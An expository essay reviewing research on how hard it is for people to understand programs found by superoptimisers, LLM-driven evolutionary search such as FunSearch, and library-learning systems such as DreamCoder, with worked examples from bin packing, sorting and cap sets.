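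In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and they presume that DeepMind's team did the same. The minimum under these rules is 11 instructions, not counting the six that move the numbers in from memory and back, which agrees with AlphaDev's total of 17. Neri's programs fall outside the rules because they use a loop or other instructions. The original claim was therefore true for a restricted set of instructions, but a reader who didn't know about the restriction would take it as a claim about sorting in general.

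Ullrich and Hack also listed all 5,602 solutions of that length. These use only 23 distinct combinations of commands, and many are the same program with registers renamed or instructions reordered, so one explanation can cover many programs. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, so the shortest programs were not necessarily fast.

Readable code was about as fast as AlphaDev's, or faster, in these tests. Neri's plain C++ version compiles to 18 instructions, yet AlphaDev's took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long in Neri's tests. In Ullrich and Hack's standalone test, a handwritten version built from ordinary swaps took 6.6 milliseconds, while AlphaDev's took 6.7.

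### Random changes instead of enumeration

Enumeration takes too long beyond a dozen or so instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program to reach longer ones. Its system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It scores each version by combining how wrong the output is with how slow the code is likely to be. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so that it doesn't get stuck. A theorem prover then compares promising candidates with the original.

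Schkufza and colleagues' main example is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE's 11-instruction version ran 1.6 times as fast as the code produced by gcc, a standard compiler, with full optimisation. They explained that STOKE used a single processor instruction for a large multiplication that gcc had built out of four smaller ones. They also explained the line `mov edx, edx`, which looks pointless because it copies half of a register onto itself. On this processor, the instruction also clears the other half, as the routine requires.

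Searching for speed doesn't always make code stranger. *Hacker's Delight*, a collection of low-level programming tricks, has a function that cycles through three values, turning a into b, b into c and c into a:

```
((-(x == c)) & (a ^ c)) ^ ((-(x == a)) & (b ^ c)) ^ c
```

A person wrote this code to save time on processors that lack a conditional copy instruction, and compilers translated it literally. Working from the compiled code, STOKE found the plain method, which takes five lines and copies one value or another depending on x. In this case the search replaced hard-to-read human code with something simpler, because a newer processor made the obvious method fast.

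Recognizing a known algorithm in synthesized code can also save the effort of explaining it. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports a 14-instruction sorting program found by the MAKESPEARE system. The program turned out to be comb sort, a known method that compares distant items first and gradually narrows the gap. It shrinks the gap by a factor of 3/4, as one of the original human versions does. A reader who knows comb sort can apply decades of existing analysis to the program instead of working it out from scratch.

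### What compression takes away

Compressed code often depends on unstated conditions. The swap move depends on B ≤ C, which an earlier part of the routine guarantees. In ordinary code a programmer might check this condition or at least mention it, but a check adds instructions, so a search for short code will drop it. The reader then has to look elsewhere for the condition, and a 17-instruction program has few places to look.

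It also makes one instruction serve several purposes. VarInt, a format for storing numbers compactly, uses the top bit of each byte to show whether another byte follows. A program normally tests that bit with one instruction and clears it with another. In the supplement to their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues describe how AlphaDev did both with a single addition. The number 300, for example, takes two bytes, and the first is 172. Adding −128 leaves 44, the part that belongs to the number, and sets a flag showing that the bit was there. Someone reading the line sees only that the program adds a negative constant. The averaging program that so few students could complete, with its starting total of −99999, saved space in a similar way.

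A more general argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data in a fixed programming language. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the results.

Suppose that P is the shortest program producing some data, and that P has a pattern that lets a much shorter text Q generate it. A program that generates P from Q and runs it would produce the same data and, apart from a small fixed overhead, would be shorter than P. This contradicts the assumption that P is the shortest. So a shortest program has no substantial pattern, and would give readers very little to group into chunks.

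The argument is sound, but it applies less directly to real machine code than it may seem to. Ullrich and Hack proved that the shortest routine for sorting four numbers, under their rules, has 20 instructions. The standard human routine is that short, and it repeats the same four-instruction swap five times, so a shortest program can have an obvious pattern. The pattern survives because their instruction set has no loops, and even where loops exist, using one in a program this small can add more instructions than it removes. A program is also shortest only relative to a given language, and a reader may know useful idioms that the language doesn't include.

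For long programs, the difficulty is instead that no general method can find the shortest version. Large synthesized programs will therefore usually be somewhat longer than necessary, and may contain patterns, whatever their producer was trying to minimise. Even an incompressible program can be explained, but a complete explanation can't be much shorter than the program. Massalin's paragraph on signum, for example, is far longer than the four instructions it explains.

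### Assembly and kernels written by language models

Language models have taken this kind of optimisation well beyond a dozen instructions. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs from gcc's optimised output and trained a model to rewrite such programs for speed. The programs averaged 130 lines, many times longer than those in earlier collections. The model's reward was equal to the speedup if the new version passed every test, and zero otherwise. After training, 95% of its rewrites of held-out programs passed the tests, and on average the programs ran 1.46 times as fast as gcc's.

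That reward does not favour code that people can explain. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because earlier methods that used formal verification could handle only small programs without loops. Each program comes with the C code that gcc compiled it from, so a reader can find out what the assembly should do. But the C code does not explain how the rewritten version does it, and 130 lines is already ten times the length of the longest programs Massalin inspected by hand.

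Coding agents have also optimised kernels, the routines that graphics processors run to do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent work for seven days without human help on an attention kernel, a central part of most language models. The agent tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which experts had spent months optimising.

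Chen and colleagues analysed the agent's improvements and traced them to register use, instruction scheduling and the division of work across the processor. They had more evidence to work from than Massalin did. The agent wrote mostly in a programming language rather than machine code, could consult the source of FlashAttention-4, and saved each version with its score, so an analyst could compare successive versions. They later asked the agent to adapt the kernel to a related kind of attention, which took about 30 minutes. The agent's success doesn't show that a person could have changed the code safely.

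Human direction can supply part of the explanation for machine-written code in advance. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Baidu, reports on a contest to write kernels with coding agents. Kernels that agents wrote with expert guidance outperformed those from fully automatic runs. If an expert told the agent which optimisation to try, a later reader can at least ask what the plan was. For now, the faster kernels may therefore also be easier to explain, though the contest measured only their speed.

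### From a dozen instructions to thousands

The well-explained programs in this field are very short, with 4 instructions for signum, 11 for the OpenSSL routine, and 17 for sorting three numbers. The people who explained them were mostly the experts who had built the search, and they could choose which results to present. Massalin took a little over 100 words to explain signum. At that rate, explaining 4,000 instructions would take more than 100,000 words.

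That estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to length, which is optimistic if any instruction can depend on any other. A 17-instruction program has 136 pairs of instructions that might interact, and a 4,000-instruction program has about eight million. Most pairs in a real program don't interact, but in code without stated assumptions or helpful names, the reader has to find out which ones do.

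A program is easier to understand when it is divided into parts with clear jobs. The longest program in Massalin's paper, 18 instructions, converts eight decimal digits into an ordinary binary number. Massalin had the superoptimizer produce it in three pieces because it could not search for a program that long in one run. The first piece is the two-digit converter, working on four pairs of digits at once. To understand it, a reader only needs to know that the computer stores the digits H and L as 16H + L, so subtracting 6H leaves 10H + L. justine makes a similar point about AlphaDev's routine for five numbers, which uses 11 registers on one type of processor. Eleven changing values are too many to hold in mind, but the C++ version is six calls to two small functions.

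A search that treats the whole program as one problem need not keep to such boundaries. Schkufza and colleagues observe that no series of small improvements leads from the compiler's multiplication routine to STOKE's. An explanation therefore can't start from the familiar version and work toward the new one in small steps. A reader can instead work through STOKE's 11 instructions from scratch, but this would be far harder with 4,000.

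*CuAsmRL* (2025) comes closest to a worked example at that size, but it avoids the problem by explaining only the changes. It uses reinforcement learning to speed up kernels that can run to thousands of lines of machine code. It only swaps memory instructions with the line above or below, which made the test kernels 2% to 26% faster. NVIDIA publishes no official definition of what these instructions do, so the researchers could not formally prove the new order correct. Instead, they ran random tests and then checked the reordering by hand, one step at a time. They could do this because each step was small and the original kernel had been compiled from human-written code. If a search had produced all those thousands of lines from scratch, they would have had no familiar version to start from.

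## Programs found by evolutionary search

An evolutionary search repeatedly varies a population of programs, runs each new candidate to get a score, and keeps the best. If the goal is a program that computes square roots, for example, the score could be the number of test inputs for which a candidate gives the right answer. A candidate that gets 60 out of 100 will probably have more offspring than one that gets 40, regardless of what their code looks like.

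This loop doesn't reward clarity, because it scores a program only on what it does when it runs. Two candidates that behave identically get the same score, even if one is plain and the other works through a series of coincidences. There are far more convoluted ways to compute a function than plain ones, so the search will usually return a convoluted one.

### Evidence from before language models

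Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, varies programs mainly by swapping random pieces between two of them. Researchers soon noticed that programs kept growing after their scores had stopped improving, and called this bloat. Much of the extra code, such as `x + 0` or a branch whose condition is never true, has no effect.

One explanation for why evolved programs grow is that useless code protects the useful code around it. A random swap of code usually damages a working program, but a swap that lands in code with no effect does no harm, so programs with more useless code have more working offspring. Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so random variation tends to make programs longer. A third is that swapping produces many tiny programs that score badly and die out, leaving the larger ones to breed. Researchers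 have not settled on a single cause. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the score, but if the penalty is too heavy, the search ends up with a tiny program that does the job badly.

Evolved programs can be hard to understand even when they contain little bloat to delete. The best network for sorting sixteen numbers that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved and reported in 1990 used 61 comparisons, one more than the best known human design, so it had little room for padding. Hillis later wrote of studying the evolved sorting programs carefully and finding no explanation simpler than the instructions themselves. Anyone can still check such a network by testing it on all 65,536 arrangements of sixteen zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort any sixteen numbers.

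In 1996, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose wiring is set by a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one using a hundred of the chip's cells and no clock. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. The bits described the wiring completely, but the circuit relied on physical quirks of the silicon that aren't shown in a wiring diagram. Ordinary software depends less on the physical details of its hardware, but an evolved program can still depend on facts about its test data that don't appear in its code.

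### Letting a language model propose the changes

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces random swaps with suggestions from a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote most of each program by hand and evolved only one function inside it. The system shows the model two earlier versions of that function, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, and an empty v2 to complete. It runs the completed version, discards it if it crashes or gives invalid output, and otherwise adds it to the population. Each experiment used on the order of a million samples from the model.

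Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, notes that the model never learns what the overall program is. It can therefore supply familiar-looking code but can't be following a plan for the whole program.

Even so, there are reasons to expect a search guided by a language model to produce clearer programs than genetic programming does. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) explains that a language model provides a sense in which two Python programs are similar, so the search can move between programs that a person might also consider similar. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when choosing which to show the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that its programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they meant easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. However, the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search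 with large language models* notes that they removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments before printing the functions.

### A rule that reduces to two thresholds

One of the problems FunSearch was applied to is online bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. The two standard rules are FirstFit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and BestFit, which uses the fullest bin that the item fits into. FunSearch evolved a function that scores each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

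Herrmann and Pallez, who both work on scheduling and similar problems, tested whether the evolved functions were as interpretable as the claim suggested. They began with c12, the best rule for bins of size 150 and items of sizes 20 to 100. This version merges three branches that all return 0.98:

```
gap = bin - item       # room left if the item goes in this bin
if   gap <= 2:  return 4
elif gap <= 3:  return 3
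elif gap <= 5:  return 2
elif gap <= 7:  return 1
elif gap <= 9:  return 0.9
elif gap <= 12: return 0.95
elif gap <= 15: return 0.97
elif gap <= 21: return 0.98
else:           return 0.99
```

The values from 0.9 to 0.98 never affect which bin is chosen, although they look like fine tuning. An empty bin is always available, and since no item is larger than 100, it would have at least 50 left over and score 0.99. A bin that would have between 8 and 21 left over always scores lower. The function is therefore equivalent to a rule with two thresholds. If some bin would have 7 or less left over, the item goes in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it goes in the first bin that would have more than 21 left over.

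Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has room for 55 and another has room for 80. BestFit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which is wasted because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40, which a later item may fill. The FunSearch team had already described this strategy, and the supplement gives the same reason for it. But the reason isn't in the code, because the function doesn't use the minimum item size.

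Herrmann and Pallez compared the two-threshold version with c12 on 1,000 sets of 500 items. Both versions used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sets and never differed by more than one bin. Both beat BestFit by an average of 2.0%. But with fewer than 90 items, BestFit did better than c12, because a rule that keeps bins open for later items needs enough later items to fill them.

### Where reading stopped working

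The rule c14 is much shorter, but far harder to explain. FunSearch evolved it for bins of size 100 and items whose sizes cluster around 40 (a Weibull distribution). For an item of size s and a bin with room b, where c is the room in the emptiest bin, it first computes:

```
f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³
```

The next line makes this number negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. Since f is usually smallest for an empty bin, the rule so far is to use a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin. That rule would leave most bins half empty.

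The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. This makes the choice depend on the order of the bins. Take an item of size 50 and three bins with room for 60, 80 and 100, the last of them empty:

| Room in each bin, in list order | Scores before the last line | Scores after it | Bin chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | the one with room for 80 |
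| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | the empty one |

The bins are the same in both rows, but swapping the first two changes whether the rule opens a new bin. A bin now scores well if it is nearly empty and the one before it is fairly full. Each step is simple arithmetic, so the code is readable. But to work out what the rule tends to do over thousands of items, a reader would have to know which bins usually end up next to each other, and that depends on all the earlier choices.

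Herrmann and Pallez say they could get no further by reading at this point, so they turned to experiments and published only the ones that worked. Since c14 seemed to favor emptier bins, they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of WorstFit, which picks the emptiest bin already in use. When both rules reused a bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not. In those cases, the room left by WorstFit's choice would usually have been less than about 20.

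Roughly, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest bin already in use if that would leave more than about 20 in free space, and opens a new bin if not. This threshold, which they give as 20 in one place and 21 in another, appears nowhere in the code. They add that this description still differs noticeably from what c14 does. They had used the methods they would have used on a black box, so having the source code helped them little.

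### An evolved rule with an explanation attached

Evolution of Heuristics, a later system, stores each candidate program's code with a short English description, called a thought, meant to capture the idea behind it (Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez, 2025, *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*). One of its five standard prompts is an instruction to the model to remove redundant parts.

Its rule for the same bin-packing problem combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus of 0.5 for bins with more than four times the room the item needs. Herrmann and Pallez found it less opaque than c14, because each score depends only on the item and the bin, but still hard to explain. A comment in the printed code wrongly describes the bonus as a way to "penalize large bins". The item goes to the bin with the highest score, so the bonus favours them.

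A reader can work out more of this rule's behavior by algebra than of c14's. For an item of size 40, the exponential part matters only if the item would leave 0 or 1 unit of space in the bin. Otherwise, the score is highest for a bin that would have 40 left, and an empty bin scores higher than any that would have between 2 and 26 left. The rule again favors either a tight fit or a roomy one. The 26 isn't in the code either, and it changes with the size of the item, but a reader can work it out on paper.

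### Simpler rules that did as well

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three rules rely on one principle, and wrote it as a family of rules with two parameters, a and b. If placing an item would leave a bin with no more than about a of free space, each rule chooses the tightest fit. Otherwise, it applies a standard rule such as FirstFit or WorstFit, but only to bins that would have more than about b left. If no such bin exists, it opens a new one. They then tried many values of a and b on each kind of data.

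| Item sizes | Standard rule used | a and b | Average gain over BestFit | Average gain over the evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit | 5 and 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Weibull, bins of 100 | WorstFit | 1 and 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over Evolution of Heuristics |

The gains over the evolved rules are small, but they show that c14's opacity had no benefit. Tuning took minutes on a laptop. The researchers concede that they had an advantage, since FunSearch had already shown that a better rule than BestFit existed.

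The evolved rules also fail when the data change. Herrmann and Pallez report that a 2025 benchmark by Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart found that many such rules worked well only on narrow groups of problems. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests on larger items, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on the graph. A fixed choice of a and b has the same weakness, but someone who knows that b should reflect the smallest common item can choose a new value, while c14 has no number that plainly corresponds to b.

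The two sides use partly different standards. FunSearch's programs only had to be easier to understand than a list of numbers. That makes sense for a mathematical object, which can be written out in full, but a packing rule has no such list to compare it with. Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone could look at the code and predict that it would beat BestFit. That test is demanding, since even someone who understands a rule may need a simulation to know how well it performs. But c14 also fails a weaker test, because reading it doesn't reveal what it usually does. Of the 744 papers that had cited FunSearch by October 2025, 91 mentioned bin packing, and Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in its rules.

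### Symmetries that mathematicians read off the code

The best evidence for FunSearch's claim comes from pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. The cap set problem is to find how large such a collection can be. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks all the lists, and a fixed procedure then added them in that order, skipping any that would break the rule. For n = 8, it found a cap set of 512 lists, when the previous record was 496.

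The team first looked at the set itself and noticed that its first 128 lists contained no zeros. There are 256 lists without zeros, so the function had picked half of them. The code compared digits near the start of the list with digits in matching positions near the end, for three pairs in all, which suggested how the function had chosen. These 128 lists turned out to be exactly the ones without zeros in which at least two of the three pairs match. Each pair of non-zero digits matches half of the time, so at least two of the three pairs match in exactly half of the 256 lists.

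The same idea helped with the other 384 lists, but the team needed extra conditions, which it found by studying the lists further. The team's final description still names 24 permitted combinations of positions individually. The researchers got the right concept from the code but did much of the remaining work without it.

The researchers' second discovery relied more on reading the code. Mathematicians use admissible sets to build large cap sets when n is very large, and FunSearch found a function that produced an admissible set for lists of twelve digits. The function used the position i only through `i % 4`, the remainder after dividing by 4, and each of its conditions involved only digits whose positions had the same remainder. This splits the twelve positions into four groups of three, so rotating the digits within a group doesn't change how the function ranks a list.

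The team checked that the admissible set had this symmetry, and then searched only among symmetric sets. The smaller search space let FunSearch handle lists of up to 24 digits, which raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets can grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202. (The upper limit is 2.756.) The original function had contributed only 0.0004 of that increase, and the rest came from the symmetric search, which grew out of understanding the program.

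Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and notes that it depended on code a person could read. Davis gives nearly all the credit for the exchange to Jordan Ellenberg, a team member and leading expert on cap sets.

Other functions in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* are harder to read. One, which builds a large admissible set for 21 digits, adds up products of six variables with one-letter names. It also sets a variable called `coeff` to zero and never changes it, so its last line of arithmetic always adds zero. Language models can evidently produce bloat too, and the team's editing did not remove it here.

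### Refining the output by hand

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) combined FunSearch with human editing to find inputs on which well-known algorithms perform badly. Some of the best-scoring programs had a structure the researchers could interpret, while others relied on hard-coded constants and offered little insight. The researchers took the promising programs, deleted whatever they could without lowering the score, and simplified what remained. They then either tried to prove a general result or gave the simplified program back to FunSearch.

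In one problem, the researchers looked for a set of items that would make BestFit use many more bins than necessary when the items arrive in random order. An ordinary numerical search found 13 apparently unrelated sizes, from 0.003 to 0.540 of a bin, for which BestFit used 1.478 times as many bins as needed. FunSearch's program gave 14 items of only four sizes, with a ratio of 1.497. The researchers simplified this to six items that each take up one-sixth of a bin and seven that each take up one-seventh. Each group exactly fills a bin, so the best packing is obvious. With larger numbers in place of six and seven, the ratio approaches 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the best previous result.

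The researchers improved the results on three other problems. On one, a puzzle about placing fuel along a circular route, FunSearch's program reached a ratio of 3.05 and the edited version reached 4.65. Both results disproved a conjecture that the ratio could never exceed 2. In each case the researchers understood the program well enough to change it and get a better result, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description would be. But they had set aside the programs they understood little of.

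### Putting simplicity into the score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, succeeded FunSearch. The company reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines was recovering about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also said it had preferred this rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug it. This is better evidence of legibility than a claim about a research prototype, since engineers are responsible for the code they deploy. However, it concerns one short rule, and the company didn't report testing how well anyone understood it.

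Experts find evolved programs much less clear when they look at a whole population of them. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed eight programmers and researchers a run of 50 programs from a similar system. The participants consistently said that the code and scores did not convey the strategy behind each program. A member of the research team who knew the system well had been pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The team then built a tool that explains evolved programs. Twelve people rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 on average with the tool, compared with 4.65 with the original display. These ratings reflect how well people felt they understood, and the researchers warn that the generated explanations can be plausible but wrong.

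A more direct approach is to reward simplicity during the search. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this with AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. They scored each program on how well it predicted the players' moves and on its Halstead effort, which uses counts of operators and operands to estimate how hard code is to understand. Many of the resulting programs predicted about equally well but differed in complexity. From these they chose the simplest whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best, where random guessing scores 0.333.

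Choosing simpler programs reduced accuracy very little here, and the chosen programs were simple enough to compare. The program for human players kept a running count of the opponent's moves, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a table of which move tended to follow which. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why Gemini won more often, although they call the programs hypotheses about the players. The search began from a template in which people had already named the inputs, such as `opponent_choice`. Halstead effort doesn't account for such names, since replacing them all with single letters would leave it unchanged.

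Other teams have tried different measures of clarity. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for exact pairings between two kinds of mathematical object. A language model scored the programs, with instructions to favor simple, intuitive ones over those that seemed arbitrary or handled many separate cases. A model can judge qualities that a formula can't, but the search may also find programs that score well without being clear. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) evolves code to be more complex to make harder test problems. Because complexity alone can make code unlike anything developers write, the method also rewards readability, measured against real software.

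The FunSearch team used a measure specific to its problem. After finding the function for twelve-digit admissible sets, it evolved the function further with a small penalty for each list that the function ranked above some member of the set but that the fixed procedure had to reject. When there are few such lists, the function itself describes the set, without relying on the procedure to correct it. The penalty was a millionth of a point per list, while each member of the set added a whole point. There are only 531,441 lists of twelve digits, so the total penalty was always less than one point, and a clearer function could not score higher if it produced a smaller set. The new function was longer, but the team found its regularities easier to see.

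### Why some programs gave up their secrets

Length was a poor predictor of whether people could explain a program. Readers couldn't explain the rule c14, which is three lines of arithmetic, but c12 reduces to two thresholds despite having eleven branches. The admissible-set function became clearer when it got longer. FunSearch's bias toward short programs may remove some clutter, but it doesn't select for legibility.

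Legibility depended more on how much a reader had to consider at once. In c12, a bin's score depends on a single number, the gap, so a reader can work through every case. In the admissible-set function, each condition involves only one group of three positions. In c14, a bin's score depends on a neighbouring bin, whose contents depend on everything packed so far. Quan and colleagues found that even when a language model had to write a complete packing program, it spent nearly all its effort refining the scoring formula. If that is typical, evolved code will often consist of a clear human-written framework around a formula that gets harder and harder to follow.

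Having something exact to check an explanation against also helped. The cap set researchers could compare their guesses with 512 known lists, and Nikoleit and colleagues could delete a line and immediately see whether the score fell. In bin packing, the result is an average over random items, so several explanations may fit it about equally well, and a rule may succeed because of properties of the data.

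As with superoptimized code, the people who succeeded in explaining these programs were experts who could choose which ones to explain. None of the teams reported what proportion of its evolved programs an expert could explain. The evolved functions were also short enough to print on a page, and people had written the surrounding code.

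## How a system invents its own library functions

A person supplies the operations an evolved program uses, though the program may combine them strangely. A library-learning system adds new operations. It solves some tasks, finds structure that recurs in the solutions, turns that structure into a function, and searches again with the function available.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that works in rounds of three phases. In the first, called waking, it tries to solve a batch of tasks, each specified by one or a few examples, and keeps up to five working programs per task. In the second, it looks for functions that would make those programs shorter and adds them to its library. In the third, called dreaming, it trains a neural network on its past solutions and on random programs written with the new library. The network then steers the next search towards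 promising combinations.

Invented functions make programs shorter, and a search can find shorter programs much sooner. After six rounds, DreamCoder found a program for sorting lists of numbers in under ten minutes. The program makes five function calls. The same program written in the operations the system started with makes 32, and a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

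### When a function pays for itself

To decide which functions to add, the system weighs what they save against what they cost. Stripped of its probabilities, DreamCoder's objective is to choose the library L that minimises

```
size(L) + size(p1 | L) + size(p2 | L) + ... + size(pn | L)
```

Here p1 to pn are the solved programs, and size(p | L) is the length of the shortest version of p that the system can write using the functions in L. A call to a library function counts as one symbol, however long its definition is. The first term stops the system from storing every solution as a new function.

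Suppose a system has solved five tasks about a list x. In this made-up example, every name, number and operator counts as one symbol, and brackets don't count.

| Original program | Size | With h1 | Size | With h1 and h2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum(x) / length(x) | 5 | h1(x) | 2 | h1(x) | 2 |
| 9 × (sum(x) / length(x)) | 7 | 9 × h1(x) | 4 | 9 × h1(x) | 4 |
| 1 + sum(x) / length(x) | 7 | 1 + h1(x) | 4 | h2(x) | 2 |
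| 2 × (1 + sum(x) / length(x)) | 9 | 2 × (1 + h1(x)) | 6 | 2 × h2(x) | 4 |
| 50 − (1 + sum(x) / length(x)) | 9 | 50 − (1 + h1(x)) | 6 | 50 − h2(x) | 4 |
| Definitions | 0 | | 5 | | 9 |
| **Total** | **37** | | **27** | | **25** |

The first new function, h1(x) = sum(x) / length(x), takes five symbols to define and saves three each time it is used, so it makes the total code shorter once it has been used twice. The second, h2(x) = 1 + h1(x), takes four symbols to define and saves two in each of three programs. Anyone would recognise h1 as the average, but h2 is "one more than the average" and is in the library only because three of the tasks happened to add 1.

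*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a faster tool that looks for such patterns directly. Stitch starts with an empty template, fills in one gap at a time, and abandons any partial pattern that cannot beat the best function found so far. A pattern's value is roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits.

In the paper's example, Stitch derives the function fn0(a, b) = 3 + a × b from three short programs. Counted as above, the programs shrink from 25 symbols to 19, but the definition adds five, so the net saving is one symbol. Few programmers would think of "multiply and add 3" as a single operation. The 3 was the same in all three places, and Stitch builds such constants into the definition. A reader can't tell from the definition whether the 3 means something or is a coincidence of the examples.

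DreamCoder can find patterns that programs share even when their text differs. It solved one task by doubling every number in a list and another by subtracting 1 from each, and the two programs had little useful text in common. Each had about 10¹⁴ equivalent rewritings within the system's limits. DreamCoder represented these compactly and found a form that exposed `map`, the standard function for applying an operation to every item in a list. Stitch needs a separate rewriting step to find such functions, but it runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

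That speed lets Stitch handle collections that were too large for DreamCoder. In tests on eight collections of 250 drawing and building programs, Bowers and colleagues limited Stitch to ten new functions. These functions made programs that had not been used to find them 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter on average. Programs for drawing nuts and bolts shrank from about 76 symbols to about seven. The collections suited the method because their creators had designed them with nested structure.

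### One short line, many definitions

Because later functions can call earlier ones, a short line may depend on a long chain of definitions. DreamCoder's predecessor, EC2, provides a real example. Ellis, Morales and colleagues print part of the library it learned for fitting curves to data. In ordinary notation, with c for any constant that the system fits to the data, it begins:

| Function | Definition | Fully expanded | Symbols when expanded |
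|---|---|---|---|
| f0(x) | x + c | x + c | 3 |
| f1(x) | f0(c × x) | c × x + c | 5 |
| f2(x) | f1(x × f0(x)) | c × x × (x + c) + c | 9 |
| f3(x) | f0(x × f2(x)) | x × (c × x × (x + c) + c) + c | 13 |
| f4(x) | f0(x × f3(x)) | x × (x × (c × x × (x + c) + c) + c) + c | 17 |

The expression f4(x) has two symbols, but it depends on five levels of definitions and expands to 17 symbols. A reader with some algebra may recognize the expanded version as a polynomial of degree four. The five definitions contain 22 symbols in total, so someone who looks up each one reads more than they would without the library. They also have to keep track of x, which stands for something different in each call, and c, which can be a different number each time.

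EC2 named the functions only by number, f0 to f6, and the researchers added short descriptions of f4 and f6. Even they seem to have made a mistake with f6. They describe it as a rational function (one polynomial divided by another), but its printed code, f4(f0(x)), is another polynomial of degree four.

Other functions in EC2's library almost match familiar concepts. One finds the largest number in a list by comparing each item with the largest so far, but it starts from 0, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Another checks whether a list contains a given value. It needs to start from "false", but the system had no constant for false, so the function uses the result of checking whether the list is empty. As a result, it wrongly returns true for an empty list. The descriptions "maximum element" and "contains" omit these exceptions, which are easy to miss because a reader who relies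 on the familiar concept will usually be right.

The helpers g1 and g2 in DreamCoder's sorting program belong to a similar chain, which starts with a function for filtering lists. An earlier version of the paper, *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), puts g1 four layers deep and calls it "nth largest", although the g1 that Nazari and colleagues print returns the nth smallest.

Expansion can be much faster than in these examples. If each function calls the one below it twice, ten layers produce 1,024 calls to the function at the bottom. Across DreamCoder's test domains, library depth also correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.79), so a team that keeps whichever library solves the most tasks may end up with one of the most deeply nested.

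### Human concepts and accidental savings

Many of DreamCoder's functions match concepts that people use. DreamCoder learned routines for polygons, circles and spirals from drawing tasks, and for arches, staircases and bridges from building tasks. It built vector operations and a general inverse-square law from data on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and used the law for both gravity and electric force.

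Better compression can bring a library closer to human ideas. Given 20 beginners' programming exercises and a few primitives from 1959, DreamCoder reinvented `fold`, which reduces a list to a single result, and `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It then defined its other list functions in terms of these two, as one school of human programmers does. Its library had 11 functions. EC2, which is worse at finding hidden patterns, produced a library of 14 more specialised functions and couldn't solve the harder exercises.

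The 2021 paper also acknowledges that some drawing routines, which it calls "s-curve" and "arc", "may be less interpretable" even though they were useful for many tasks. The researchers chose all these examples, and the tasks came from human concepts. A system trained on pictures of polygons is likely to learn a polygon function. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many learned functions match concepts people already have.

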